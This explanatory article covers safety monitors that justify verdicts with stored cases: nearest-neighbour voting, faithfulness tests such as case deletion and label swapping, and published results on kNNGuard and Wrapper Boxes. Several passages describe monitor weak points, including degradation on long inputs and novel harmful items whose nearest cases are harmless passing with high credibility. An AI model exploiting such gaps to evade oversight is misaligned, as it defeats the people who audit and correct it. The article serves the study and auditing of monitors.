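# Example-based explanations in auditable and contestable safety monitors

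## What is a safety monitor that explains itself with stored cases?

A safety monitor, also called a guardrail, is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, its outputs, or an AI agent's planned actions, and decides whether to allow or flag them. Its decision on one item is called a verdict. Depending on the operator's settings, a flag blocks the item, sends it to a human reviewer, or only logs it. Most monitors are themselves machine-learning models, so nobody can trace a wrong verdict to a faulty line of code, and people who have to act on a verdict or are affected by it want to know the basis for it. One way to explain a verdict is to show stored cases, which are earlier items that already have a label and sometimes a written reason for it. The stored cases a monitor can consult are its case library.

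Monitors can run at several points. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four: the user's message before the model receives it, the model's final output, the action and data that an agent proposes to send to a tool, and whatever the tool sends back. OpenAI's developer documentation adds a pause for human approval before an agent cancels or edits something or runs a shell command. Online platforms also monitor what people post. The monitor's position affects what a stored case has to contain. A chat message often makes sense alone, but a stored agent action is of little use without the task around it, because "delete this folder" is harmless in one task and harmful in another.

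### A label, a reason or a set of cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How do I open the lock of a flat without the key?", and the monitor flags the question. At a minimum, the monitor returns a label, such as "flagged: burglary". Many monitors return nothing more, and they lose little accuracy by leaving out an explanation. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small language model twice on the same data, once to write out its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The version that wrote out its reasoning scored 81.35 on F1, and the other scored 81.42. F1 is a measure out of 100 that rises when a monitor catches more harmful items and falls when it flags more harmless ones.

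A written reason, such as "the user wants to enter a dwelling, and nothing in the message shows that they live there", gives the reader more information. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a monitor that gives written reasons. The operator supplies a written policy along with the item, and the model returns a conclusion and its reasoning. In the older design, engineers train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, and it has to infer the policy from those examples because the policy is not part of its input.

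The written reason may have had little to do with the verdict. When Na had a reasoning monitor rewrite its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A monitor that reasoned its way to the same answer each time could also produce this result. But the model's internal state indicated "harmful" about as strongly early in the reasoning as at the end, which suggests that the text mostly justified a decision already made. Na still grants that an operator can audit such a text.

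Stored cases are a different kind of evidence from written reasons. The monitor might show the user's question next to five earlier questions and the labels people gave them. These cases existed before the dispute, so nobody wrote them to fit it, and a reader can disagree with any one of them. Like written reasons, though, a case can be plausible (convincing to a person) without being faithful (true to what produced the verdict).

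### From text to a vote

To find similar cases, a computer compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. Models learn to give texts with related meanings similar lists, so the distance between two lists can serve as a measure of how much the texts differ in meaning. One popular small sentence encoder produces 384 numbers per text.

A common measure is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two lists when we draw them as arrows:

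$$d(q, x) = 1 - \frac{q \cdot x}{\|q\|\,\|x\|}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the new item and $x$ is the embedding of a stored case. For example, the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so the dot product in the numerator is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. Embeddings that point in the same direction have distance 0, and embeddings at right angles have distance 1.

Retrieval means computing this distance from the new item to the stored cases and keeping the *k* closest. In a nearest-neighbour vote (kNN, for *k* nearest neighbours), the new item then takes the majority label of those *k* cases. Many systems let closer cases count for more, for instance by giving each case the weight $w_i = 1/d_i$. With $y_i = 1$ for a flagged case and $y_i = 0$ for an allowed one, the score is the flagged share of the total weight:

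$$s(q) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

One existing monitor of this kind, *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026), matches a prompt against a small library of safe and unsafe prompts. Its reported accuracy across six domains is comparable to or better than that of specially trained monitors. An operator adapts it to a new domain by changing the labelled cases, with no training. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives the settings as 50 allowed and 50 rejected cases, *k* = 13, and the inverse-distance weights above. The monitor runs the vote on a sentence embedding and on a language model's internal activations at nine depths, then combines the scores.

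Retrieval always returns *k* cases, even if nothing in the library resembles the item. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a library of only short ones. On harmful-content detection, the score for the vote over internal activations fell from 0.742 to 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The combined score held up better, at 0.721, and a second library of longer cases raised the combined score to 0.886. A display that lists the nearest cases without their distances would hide a poor match from the reader.

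### The lock question, case by case

Let *k* be 5, and let the monitor retrieve the following cases for the question about the flat. The cases and distances are invented.

| Stored case | Label | Distance | Reviewer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've locked myself out of my flat, how do I get back in?" | allowed | 0.10 | Own home |
| "How do I open a flat door without leaving marks?" | flagged | 0.20 | Wants to hide the entry |
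| "How can I get into my ex's flat while she's at work?" | flagged | 0.25 | Someone else's home |
| "Which locks on rented flats are quickest to pick?" | flagged | 0.25 | Looking for targets |
| "What do burglars use on a cylinder lock?" | flagged | 0.40 | Burglary method |

Four of the five cases carry a flag, so a plain vote flags the question with a score of 0.8. In the weighted vote, the allowed case has weight 10 and the flagged ones have weights 5, 4, 4 and 2.5, so the score is 15.5 out of 25.5, or about 0.61. If the allowed case were at distance 0.05 instead, its weight would double and the score would drop to about 0.44. With a threshold of one half, the monitor would then allow the question, even though the five cases and their labels are the same.

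The decision record would hold the user's question, the verdict, the score and threshold, the voting rule, and each retrieved case's text, label, distance, reason, date and reviewer. It should also include the versions of the embedding model and the case library, because changing either can change which cases the monitor retrieves.

The reasons column shows that each flagged case has something the user's question lacks: a wish to leave no marks, a named victim, a search for easy targets, or an interest in burglars. The question also does not establish that the flat is the user's own. A reader with this record can see that the library holds no case quite like this one, which "flagged: burglary" alone would not show.

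At least one commercial service already uses precedent. Moderation API's *Casebook* stores human decisions to allow or reject content and applies them to similar content later. According to Moderation API, it gives a verdict only when agreement among the matching cases is at least 0.8, so the lock question would only just qualify if each case counted equally. The question might still go to a person, because under the rules in Moderation API's *How the casebook rules*, a rejected case counts only against content that the operator's policies flag for the same thing.

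A monitor can use a case library without taking a vote. In a retrieved-case judge, a language model receives similar cases in its prompt and gives the verdict, though it may or may not follow those cases. In another design, an ordinary classifier gives the verdict and the monitor looks up cases afterwards. Many operators use no cases at all. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), for example, compared embedding retrieval, a language-model classifier, a hybrid of the two and a specially trained classifier, and chose the language model for its balance of speed, simple deployment and performance across different agents.

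### What else can serve as an example

The four flagged questions in the table support the verdict because they are similar cases with the same label. The locked-out tenant is a similar case with the opposite label, and it shows roughly where the boundary between flagged and allowed questions lies. Some monitors cannot show a user a similar question that they allowed. The monitor in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) stores only harmful queries, because these cluster tightly while harmless ones scatter, and it judges a new query by its average distance to the nearest stored ones.

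A counterfactual is an altered version of the item that would get the other label. "How do I open the lock of my own flat? I've lost the key" might be one, and the operator can check by running it through the monitor. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) also use the word for the closest real training example on which the model's prediction differs. The distinction matters to a flagged user because a real stored case has a history that one can look up, while an altered sentence shows only how the monitor reacts. Their survey also covers the semi-factual, which is the item least similar to the original that still gets the same verdict. If a trainee locksmith's question about flat doors is also flagged, the user learns that stating a profession would not have helped.

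A prototype is a representative example, or a learned point that stands for several examples. The typical burglary question could serve as one. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* describes a method that moderates inputs with prototypes taken from a language model's internal representations. Each of these prototypes is a list of numbers with no text to read, so the operator would have to show people a real case that lies near it.

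Influential training examples are those with the largest effect on the model during training, and they need not resemble the item being judged. For example, a batch of mislabelled posts about bicycle theft might have affected the monitor's judgments about locks more than any question about flats did, and a similarity search could miss those posts.

### Where the idea comes from

Explanation by example grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions of old ones. Poché and colleagues describe its standard cycle, which Aamodt and Plaza set out in 1994. The system retrieves the most similar case, reuses its solution, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains the result for future use. It can explain its answer by showing the retrieved case, because it used that case to produce the answer.

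Neural networks offered better predictions but no explanation, so researchers paired them with case libraries. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, trace the first true pairings, which they call twin systems, to 1999. Shin and Park used a network to make the prediction and a case library to explain it. To make the library's measure of similarity match the network's, one of their methods set each input feature to zero in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and gave features that changed it more a larger weight in the distance. Caruana and colleagues explained predictions of death from pneumonia by finding the past patients whose data produced the most similar activations inside the network. kNNGuard also compares activations, but its neighbours help decide the verdict, whereas Caruana's method used similar patients only to explain a prediction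 the network had already made.

In the mid-2000s a group in Dublin questioned whether the nearest case is the best one to show. They proposed showing a case that lies closer to the dividing line than the item does, because if the verdict holds for that case, it should certainly hold for the item. For the lock question, this would mean showing a flagged question that sounds more innocent than the user's own.

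Later work applied twin systems to deep networks. In a best-case example from Keane and Kenny's survey, an image classifier reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images look like sixes but are labelled 0, so the cases reveal both the error and its probable cause. The survey also distinguishes explaining how a system reached its answer from explaining why the answer is a good one, two aims that are easy to confuse. It found fewer than five papers that had adequately tested with users whether cases make a model easier to understand.

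### Who reads the cases

The reviewer has to catch a wrong verdict while the item is on the screen, with more items waiting. For the lock question, the reviewer needs to see the locked-out tenant more than a fourth burglary question. Microsoft's design guidance on showing similar examples recommends a varied first set with more on demand, and warns against similarity criteria that mean nothing to users. Variety is hard to get from a library full of near-duplicates, because the five nearest cases may be five wordings of one scam.

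The flagged user already believes the verdict is wrong and wants it changed. To contest it, the user needs a stored case to argue from, the reason for that case's label, and someone with the power to reverse the decision. The tenant's question would be a good case to argue from, but it is another user's private message, and the operator may have good reasons not to show it.

The auditor judges the monitor as a whole, which means rerunning verdicts, counting errors over thousands of items and seeing which groups of users those errors affect. A handful of well-chosen cases is nearly useless for that work. An error count is also not enough by itself. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is a misleading measure of moderation because it ignores the difference between easy and hard cases, and that platforms should aim for legitimacy. The lock question is a hard case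 because a tenant and a burglar could type the same words, and the monitor has to give both of them the same verdict.

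## When is a case a faithful explanation of a verdict?

Suppose the lock question goes to an ordinary classifier that has learned to react to the words "without the key", and the classifier flags it. A separate program then searches the case library and shows the reviewer four burglary questions, which look like plausible grounds for the flag. But the classifier would still flag the question if the operator deleted the whole library, so the cases played no part in the verdict.

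Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. The harm is similar but smaller with the lock question. A reviewer who believes the burglary cases explain the verdict will look for a wrong label among them, but correcting that label won't change the verdict.

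People cannot tell whether a case is a faithful explanation just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A case display could help reviewers in the same way if the retrieved cases happened to look odd whenever the monitor made an error.

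Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested whether citations are faithful in Command R+, a language model built to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. They took a short phrase that the model had backed with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, but the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had marked as relevant but not cited. They infer that the model often produces an answer from what it learned in training, then cites text with matching words.

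The 57% comes from passages doctored to attract a citation, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Some of the relevant passages may have supported the answer anyway, and the figure was measured on only one 2024 model answering factual questions. Still, a retrieved-case judge could likewise name a precedent that fits perfectly after reaching its verdict some other way.

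### Three meanings of one display

A screen that reads "Flagged because of these similar cases" can mean any of three things:

- **"This case was used."** The case went into the computation that produced the verdict.
- **"This case changed the outcome."** Without the case, or with the other label on it, the verdict would have been different.
- **"Items like this are treated alike."** The monitor gives the same verdict to other items that resemble the case.

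Whether a monitor used a case, whether that case changed the verdict, and whether the monitor treats similar items alike are separate questions. In the plain vote on the lock question, four of the five nearest cases carried a flag. The monitor used all four, but deleting any one of them would not change the outcome, because at least three of the five voters would still carry a flag. The classifier that reacts to "without the key" may well flag most questions that resemble the burglary cases, so "items like this are treated alike" could be true of it even though it used no cases.

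A flagged user gains most from knowing that a case changed the verdict, because that shows which label is worth disputing. Someone who wants to know how to word the next question needs to know that the monitor treats similar items alike. The operator's screen should therefore show which of these two claims is meant, and each claim needs its own kind of check.

### Did the monitor use these cases?

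*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) measures the faithfulness of case displays by completeness. A display is complete when it shows every case that supported the verdict, so showing all the cases the monitor used guarantees completeness. A vote among more cases often predicts better, but few reviewers would read two hundred. The operator can show only some of the cases that voted and give up completeness, or let fewer cases vote and perhaps give up some accuracy. Even the 13 cases that vote in kNNGuard are a lot to read for a reviewer with a queue.

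A partial display can contradict the verdict. If the monitor showed only the nearest case for the lock question, the reviewer would see the locked-out tenant, labelled "allowed", under a verdict of "flagged". Su and colleagues suggest that in such a situation it may be more intuitive to show the nearest cases whose majority matches the verdict. This makes the display consistent with the verdict, but it also lets the operator leave out cases that counted against it. A display of only the four flagged cases would even count as complete, because the tenant's case did not support the verdict, although it had more weight in the vote than any other case. A better standard for a contestable monitor is to show every case that counted in the vote, whether for or against the verdict.

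Completeness tests only the claim "this case was used", and an auditor can check that claim directly only when the program restricts the verdict to a known set of cases, as a nearest-neighbour vote does. A retrieved-case judge has all the displayed cases in its prompt, but that does not establish that the model relied on any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs verification. Su and colleagues claim only that their cases explain the vote, not the neural network that produced the embeddings.

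### Would the verdict have been different?

There are two ways to test whether a case changed the outcome. In a deletion test, the auditor removes stored cases and runs the monitor again on the same item. In a label-swap test, the auditor keeps the cases but changes their labels, which record the past decisions about them. This test is narrower because the text of the cases stays in place.

We can work through the weighted vote on the lock question by hand. When the auditor deletes a case, the sixth-nearest case replaces it in the vote. We assume this case is an allowed question at distance 0.5, which gives it a weight of 2. The original score was 0.61, and the monitor flags any score above 0.5.

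| Stored case | Label | Weight | Score after label swap | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked out of own flat | allowed | 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Open without leaving marks | flagged | 5 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Get into ex's flat | flagged | 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Quickest locks to pick | flagged | 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| What burglars use | flagged | 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Swapping the label of the question about leaving no marks moves 5 units of weight to the allowed side, and the flagged share becomes 10.5 out of 25.5. Deleting the question instead removes those 5 units and brings in the sixth case, which makes the share 10.5 out of 22.5. Either way the monitor would have allowed the lock question, so this case changed the outcome. The question about burglars also contributed to the verdict, but neither swapping its label nor deleting it would change the verdict.

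If the sixth-nearest case had been flagged, deleting the question about marks would have given 12.5 out of 22.5, or 0.56, and no single deletion would have reversed the verdict. The result of a deletion test can therefore depend on a case that never appears on the screen. Near-duplicates are a related problem, because when one copy is deleted, the others still count in the vote. To address this, Su and colleagues search for a small set of cases whose joint removal reverses the verdict. In their toxic-speech data, the median set for a nearest-neighbour vote had 211 cases.

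A retrieved-case judge has no formula to recompute, so the auditor relies more on these tests. If the auditor swaps every label in the prompt and the verdict stays the same, the labels did not decide that verdict, though the texts may have. Five retrieved questions about break-ins might make the model more likely to flag the next question, whatever their labels. Wallat and colleagues make a similar allowance for citations. When someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful model should either change its answer or reach the same answer from other evidence or from memory.

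A changed verdict is better evidence, but it has two other possible causes. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to run the unaltered prompt several times to learn how often the verdict changes anyway. The judge may also be reacting to the contradiction between a case and its label, as when a question about robbing an ex-partner's flat is labelled "allowed".

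### Does the monitor treat similar items alike?

Someone who sees a similar example expects a similar result, which is how *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes example-based explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Neither account requires the example to have affected the verdict.

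Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, supply two measures. Let $f(x)$ be the monitor's verdict on item $x$, and let $p$ be the prototype that the monitor displays for it, normally the nearest one in the library. Let $x'$ be another item drawn at random from the traffic that the monitor receives. Consistency is the chance that $x'$ gets the same verdict as $x$, given that the monitor displays the same prototype for both:

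$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, \text{the monitor displays } p \text{ for } x'\big)$$

Sufficiency is the same chance taken over every item to which the prototype applies, including items for which the monitor displays a different one. If "applies" means "lies within a distance $\tau$", the formula is:

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, d(x', p) < \tau\big)$$

Suppose the monitor displays the same burglary prototype for 100 items and flags 90 of them. The consistency is 0.90 for each flagged item and 0.10 for each of the ten allowed items, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A person who saw only the prototype and guessed "flagged" at random 90% of the time would also be right 82% of the time. Always guessing "flagged" would be right 90% of the time, so the average understates how much the prototype reveals.

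Now let $\tau$ be 0.3, and suppose 150 items lie within that distance of the prototype. These are the same 100 items and 50 more that are closer to another prototype. If the monitor flags 30 of those 50, it flags 120 of the 150, and the sufficiency for a flagged item is 0.80. The prototype predicts the monitor's verdict slightly less well across its whole neighbourhood than among the items for which the monitor displays it.

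The threshold matters because a person has to be able to tell whether a case applies. Dasgupta and colleagues consider an alternative rule, under which a prototype applies to an item when no other prototype is closer. Sufficiency then equals consistency, provided the monitor always displays the nearest prototype. But a user who has only one prototype and a new message cannot check this rule, because a library the user has never seen may contain a closer prototype. With a stated threshold, the user needs only the distance to that one prototype, though they would still need a tool to compute it because people cannot work out a numerical distance by reading. An explanation such as "We flag questions similar to this one" gives the user nothing definite to check, because it provides neither a library nor a threshold.

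When a plain nearest-neighbour vote produces both the verdict and the display, consistency is always 1, because the same neighbours give the same majority. A weighted vote loses this guarantee if the display omits the distances, because the same five lock cases can produce either verdict, depending on how close the tenant's case is. Showing the distances restores perfect consistency but creates another problem, since hardly any two items will then get the same display.

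Repetition matters because an auditor estimates these measures by comparing items that share an explanation. The estimate leaves out the item itself, so a flagged item in the prototype example scores 89/99, and an explanation that occurs only once in the sample scores zero. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a program that "explained" verdicts on film reviews by highlighting the entire review, which had a true consistency of 1 but an estimated consistency of 0. They also prove that when every explanation is different, no method of estimation can distinguish a perfect explainer from one whose consistency is 0.5. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) similarly show in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that when explanations describe a region around an item, an outside auditor needs more queries as the regions get smaller. For a weighted vote whose distances are shown,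 recomputing the vote is much easier than sampling.

Average consistency can mislead for safety monitors because most traffic is harmless. If a monitor flags 1% of items and shows the same arbitrary stored case every time, its average consistency is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98, although the display is worthless. Consistency for the flagged items alone is 0.01, so an auditor should ask for that figure separately. The measures also depend on who is using the system. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided a set of census records into two populations, one explanation method was the most consistent in the first and a different one in the second. A score measured on last year's traffic may not hold after a new kind of scam appears.

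*Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples* (Iwata and Yoshikawa, 2021) uses a simpler standard, under which an explanation is faithful on an item when a second model, built from the examples, gives the same answer as the model that made the prediction. An operator can check this without knowing the right answer. The "without the key" classifier would meet this standard on the lock question, since a vote among the displayed cases also flags it. So agreement is no evidence that the monitor used the cases. It also gets harder to achieve with fewer examples, and a reviewer only has time to read a few.

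### Why the auditor has to choose a criterion first

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, "sufficiency" in research on highlighted text usually means that the highlighted words alone are enough to preserve the model's answer, but Dasgupta and colleagues use the term for a different quantity.

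Criteria for faithfulness differ in more than name. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) break a faithfulness criterion into three components: the altered inputs it compares with the original, the rule for what counts as a favourable response from the model, and the way it combines the responses into one number. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form, then built a small model with four input features and compared three explanations of the same output.

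Shanklin and colleagues designed a model for which three criteria of faithfulness each ranked a different explanation first. Removing the model's features one at a time lowered its score of 20 by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first criterion measures how closely an explanation's numbers match those drops, so the explanation that listed exactly 12, 3, 2 and 1 ranked first. The second measures how high the score stays when only an explanation's two top-ranked features are kept, and the explanation that named the second and third features did best. The third measures how far the score falls when the two top-ranked features are removed, and the explanation that named the third and fourth did best. Because the model was built to produce this result, it proves that the choice of criterion can change which explanation ranks first, but not how often this happens.

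They argue that the reversals arise because explanations seldom specify what they assert about the model's behaviour, not because of measurement error. The criteria all require an explanation to be accurate about that behaviour, but each assumes a different assertion. A display of stored cases is equally unspecific. Their analysis covers feature scores and highlighted inputs, and it fits a retrieved-case judge fairly well because the cases are part of that judge's input. It does not cover deleting a case from a voting library, which alters the monitor itself. But the lock question shows that the same problem arises with votes. If the sixth-nearest case is flagged, three flagged cases changed the outcome according to the label-swap test, and none did according to the deletion test.

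An explanation's purpose can narrow the choice. Shanklin and colleagues take an example from credit, where a lender has to give the main reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly gives 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two would lower the score by the full 4. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. A flagged user is in much the same position and needs to see the case whose correction would reverse the verdict. This favours the label-swap test over a measure of how much each case contributed.

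An operator who runs several tests and publishes the best number can make a poor display look faithful. The auditor should therefore fix the criterion before seeing any score, by writing down which meaning of the display is being tested, which cases to change and how, what response counts, and which items to average over. For example, the auditor could draw 1,000 flagged items at random from last month's traffic, swap the labels of all the displayed cases, and report how often the verdict changes beyond its normal variation. The result is a rate, which Jacovi and Goldberg think is the right kind of answer because they expect that no explanation method will ever be strictly faithful on every input. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of item.

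## What happens when the stored cases vote on the verdict?

An ordinary neural monitor has no case library to delete from. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network to fit thousands of labelled examples, and the network then gives verdicts without using those examples again. But just before it gives a verdict, it turns the item into an embedding. An engineer can take that embedding and let stored cases vote on the verdict instead. The network then supplies only the measure of similarity, and a fixed rule applied to known cases produces the verdict.

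### Neighbours at every layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) let stored training images vote on how to classify a new one. A deep network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. They ran the training images through a trained network and kept the lists from every layer. For a new image, their program finds the 75 training images with the most similar lists at each layer and collects the labels of all these neighbours.

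Suppose a monitor did this for the lock question, with three layers and five neighbours at each. Of the 15 labels, 11 are "flagged" and 4 are "allowed", so four neighbours disagree with a flag and eleven disagree with allowing the question. To find out whether four is a lot, the method uses a calibration set, which consists of labelled items kept out of training. Let $\alpha(x, j)$ be the number of neighbours of item $x$ whose label is not $j$, and let $A$ hold the same count for each calibration item and its true label. The support for label $j$ is the share of calibration items with at least as much disagreement:

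$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

If 30 of 100 calibration items have four or more neighbours with a different label from their own, "flagged" scores 0.30. If two have eleven or more, "allowed" scores 0.02. The monitor therefore flags the question. Papernot and McDaniel call the higher score, 0.30, the credibility of the verdict.

Credibility partly solves the problem that retrieval always returns *k* cases, however poor the match. When Papernot and McDaniel gave pictures of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's confidence averaged 33%. For a network trained on house numbers and shown photographs of animals and objects, the figures were 15% and 52%. A monitor could send verdicts with low credibility to a person. But credibility measures only disagreement among the retrieved cases' labels, not their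 distance from the input, so a new kind of scam whose nearest cases are all harmless marketing emails would be allowed with high credibility.

The vote was almost as accurate as the original network on handwritten digits (99.1% compared with 99.2%) and slightly more accurate than the original networks on house numbers and traffic signs. A search for images on which a highly credible verdict contradicted the recorded label also found mistakes in the test data, such as a 4 labelled as a 9. An auditor could search a monitor's records the same way. However, the method is unwieldy as an explanation, because a network with only four layers would produce 300 votes for each verdict.

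### Three rules on one representation

Su and colleagues use a single layer and test the idea on toxic speech, which is closer to the work of a safety monitor. They first train a language model on labelled examples. Then they remove its final step, which turns the embedding into a verdict, run the training examples through the rest of the model, and store the resulting embeddings. Finally, they fit a simple rule, which they call a wrapper box, to the stored embeddings. They try three kinds of wrapper box.

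The first rule is a plain vote among the five nearest cases. The second is a decision tree, which applies yes-or-no tests to single numbers in the embedding, such as whether the 212th is above 0.4. The results lead to an end point called a leaf, and the item takes the majority label of the training cases that reached the same leaf. Those cases had the same test results as the item but may not otherwise resemble it. The third rule, called L-means, sorts the training cases into clusters and gives a new item the majority label of the cluster with the nearest centre, or average embedding.

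Their toxic-speech data came from ToxiGen, a collection of offensive and harmless statements generated by the language model GPT-3. They used the 9,900 statements that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5, and counted 4 and 5 as toxic. They trained on 6,980 of these, validated on 1,980 and tested on 940. The table gives the test results for DeBERTa-large, the best of their three main language models. Precision is the share of flagged items that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic items that the system flags. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

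| Final step | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Toxic items caught (of 284) | Harmless items flagged (of 656) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.8% | 70.5% | 73.9% | 210 | 88 |
| Five-case vote | 83.7% | 75.5% | 68.3% | 194 | 63 |
| Decision tree | 82.6% | 76.1% | 62.1% | 175 | 55 |
| Clusters | 82.2% | 71.1% | 69.4% | 197 | 80 |
| Logistic regression | 82.6% | 74.6% | 64.1% | 182 | 62 |

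The tree's published recall is slightly out of line with its other figures, which imply 61.6%.

### What the accuracy figures hide

Recall falls by 5.6 points for the vote and by about 11.9 for the tree, although accuracy stays within one point of the original in every row and Su and colleagues describe the performance as largely comparable. The vote's accuracy rises because it wrongly flags 25 fewer harmless statements and misses only 16 more toxic ones. This change benefits users who post harmless statements but harms the targets of abuse. Accuracy would reflect the loss of recall even less in a live monitor, where harmful items are much rarer than in this test. If 1% of traffic is harmful, losing 5.6 points of recall lowers accuracy by less than 0.06 points.

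The size of the loss is uncertain. Su and colleagues report that the vote's drop in recall is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but that p-value corresponds to a sample of 940, and recall depends only on the 284 toxic items. With a sample of 284, the same test gives p-values of about 0.14 for the vote and 0.002 for the tree, so chance could explain the vote's loss but is unlikely to explain the tree's. The results also vary with the language model. With Flan-T5, the vote gained 1.4 points of recall and the tree lost only about one.

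Using cases does not explain all of the loss. The last row of the table is logistic regression, which adds up the embedding's numbers with fixed weights, much as the original model's final step does. It uses no cases when it gives a verdict, but it still lost 9.9 points of recall.

One possible reason is that the network had already learned the labels of the stored cases. One cluster held 5,154 harmless statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other held 1,671 toxic and 129 harmless. Giving each item the majority label of its cluster is right for 97.8% of the training items but only 82.2% of the test items. Because the clusters separate the stored cases by label much more cleanly than they separate new items, a reviewer may well see five agreeing cases beside a wrong verdict.

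Su and colleagues also tried the method on general-purpose language models that they had not trained for the task. When they asked Gemma 7B directly whether each statement was toxic, its accuracy was 55.6%. A vote based on the same model's internal representations raised accuracy to 79.4%, which they present as a strong improvement, but recall fell from 96.5% to 58.5%. The vote missed 118 toxic statements, compared with 10 for the direct question. However, the direct question flagged more than 400 harmless statements, so few operators would want either system as it stands. One remedy would be to flag an item when two of its five neighbours are toxic, but Su and colleagues report only majority votes.

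### Performance, faithfulness and simplicity

Su and colleagues describe a three-way tradeoff between the completeness of the display, its readability, and predictive performance, and an operator can usually have two of the three.

The tradeoff is much harsher for some rules than for others. Su and colleagues got fairly similar results with one to nine neighbours in early experiments, so a short and complete display may sacrifice little performance on this task. The tree, however, was limited to three levels of splits on the ToxiGen data and so had at most eight leaves. With 6,980 training cases, an average leaf held at least 870. The two clusters held 1,800 and 5,180 cases. The tree and the clusters both base each verdict on a known set of cases, but no reviewer could check a set of that size.

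The number of cases is also a crude measure of how simple an explanation is. Su and colleagues suggest that a reader may manage three or five short posts but find a single scientific paper overwhelming. A stored agent action may be closer to the paper, because it has to be read with the task and the log that give it meaning.

Showing only the stored cases that agree with the verdict can hide an error. Human raters labelled as harmful a ToxiGen statement that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves, but the five-case vote was benign. The nearest stored case was a very similar statement about what society owes such people, labelled harmful. Omitting it for disagreeing with the verdict would remove the case most likely to alert a reviewer.

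The shortest display would be a single prototype. An operator who prefers not to store harmful material might average the embeddings of many safe responses and flag any response too far from the average. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) tested the score behind this rule, the cosine similarity between a response and the safe average, on two human-labelled collections. Random scoring would rank a safe response above an unsafe one 50% of the time. With controls for the question asked, cosine similarity did so between 46% and 55% of the time, depending on the collection and the embedding model.

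To see why this fails, suppose the average safe response has the embedding (0.5, 0) and the average unsafe response has (0.7, −0.3). Along the direction of the safe average, (1, 0), safe responses score 0.5 on average and unsafe ones 0.7, so the unsafe responses look safer. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives the direction (−0.2, 0.3), along which safe responses average −0.10 and unsafe ones −0.23, so the safe responses correctly score higher. With this correction, Kadadekar's range rose to between 59% and 74%. The result applies only to similarity with a single average, so other methods that store one kind of case may still work. L-means avoids the problem because it keeps a centre for each label.

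### How many cases have to go?

A person who disputes a verdict could look for the smallest set of stored cases whose removal would have changed it. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, proposed this as a way of contesting a prediction. If those cases are mislabelled or irrelevant, that is an argument for overturning the verdict. Their method estimates how a simple classifier would have changed without certain cases, because retraining it for every possible set would take far too long.

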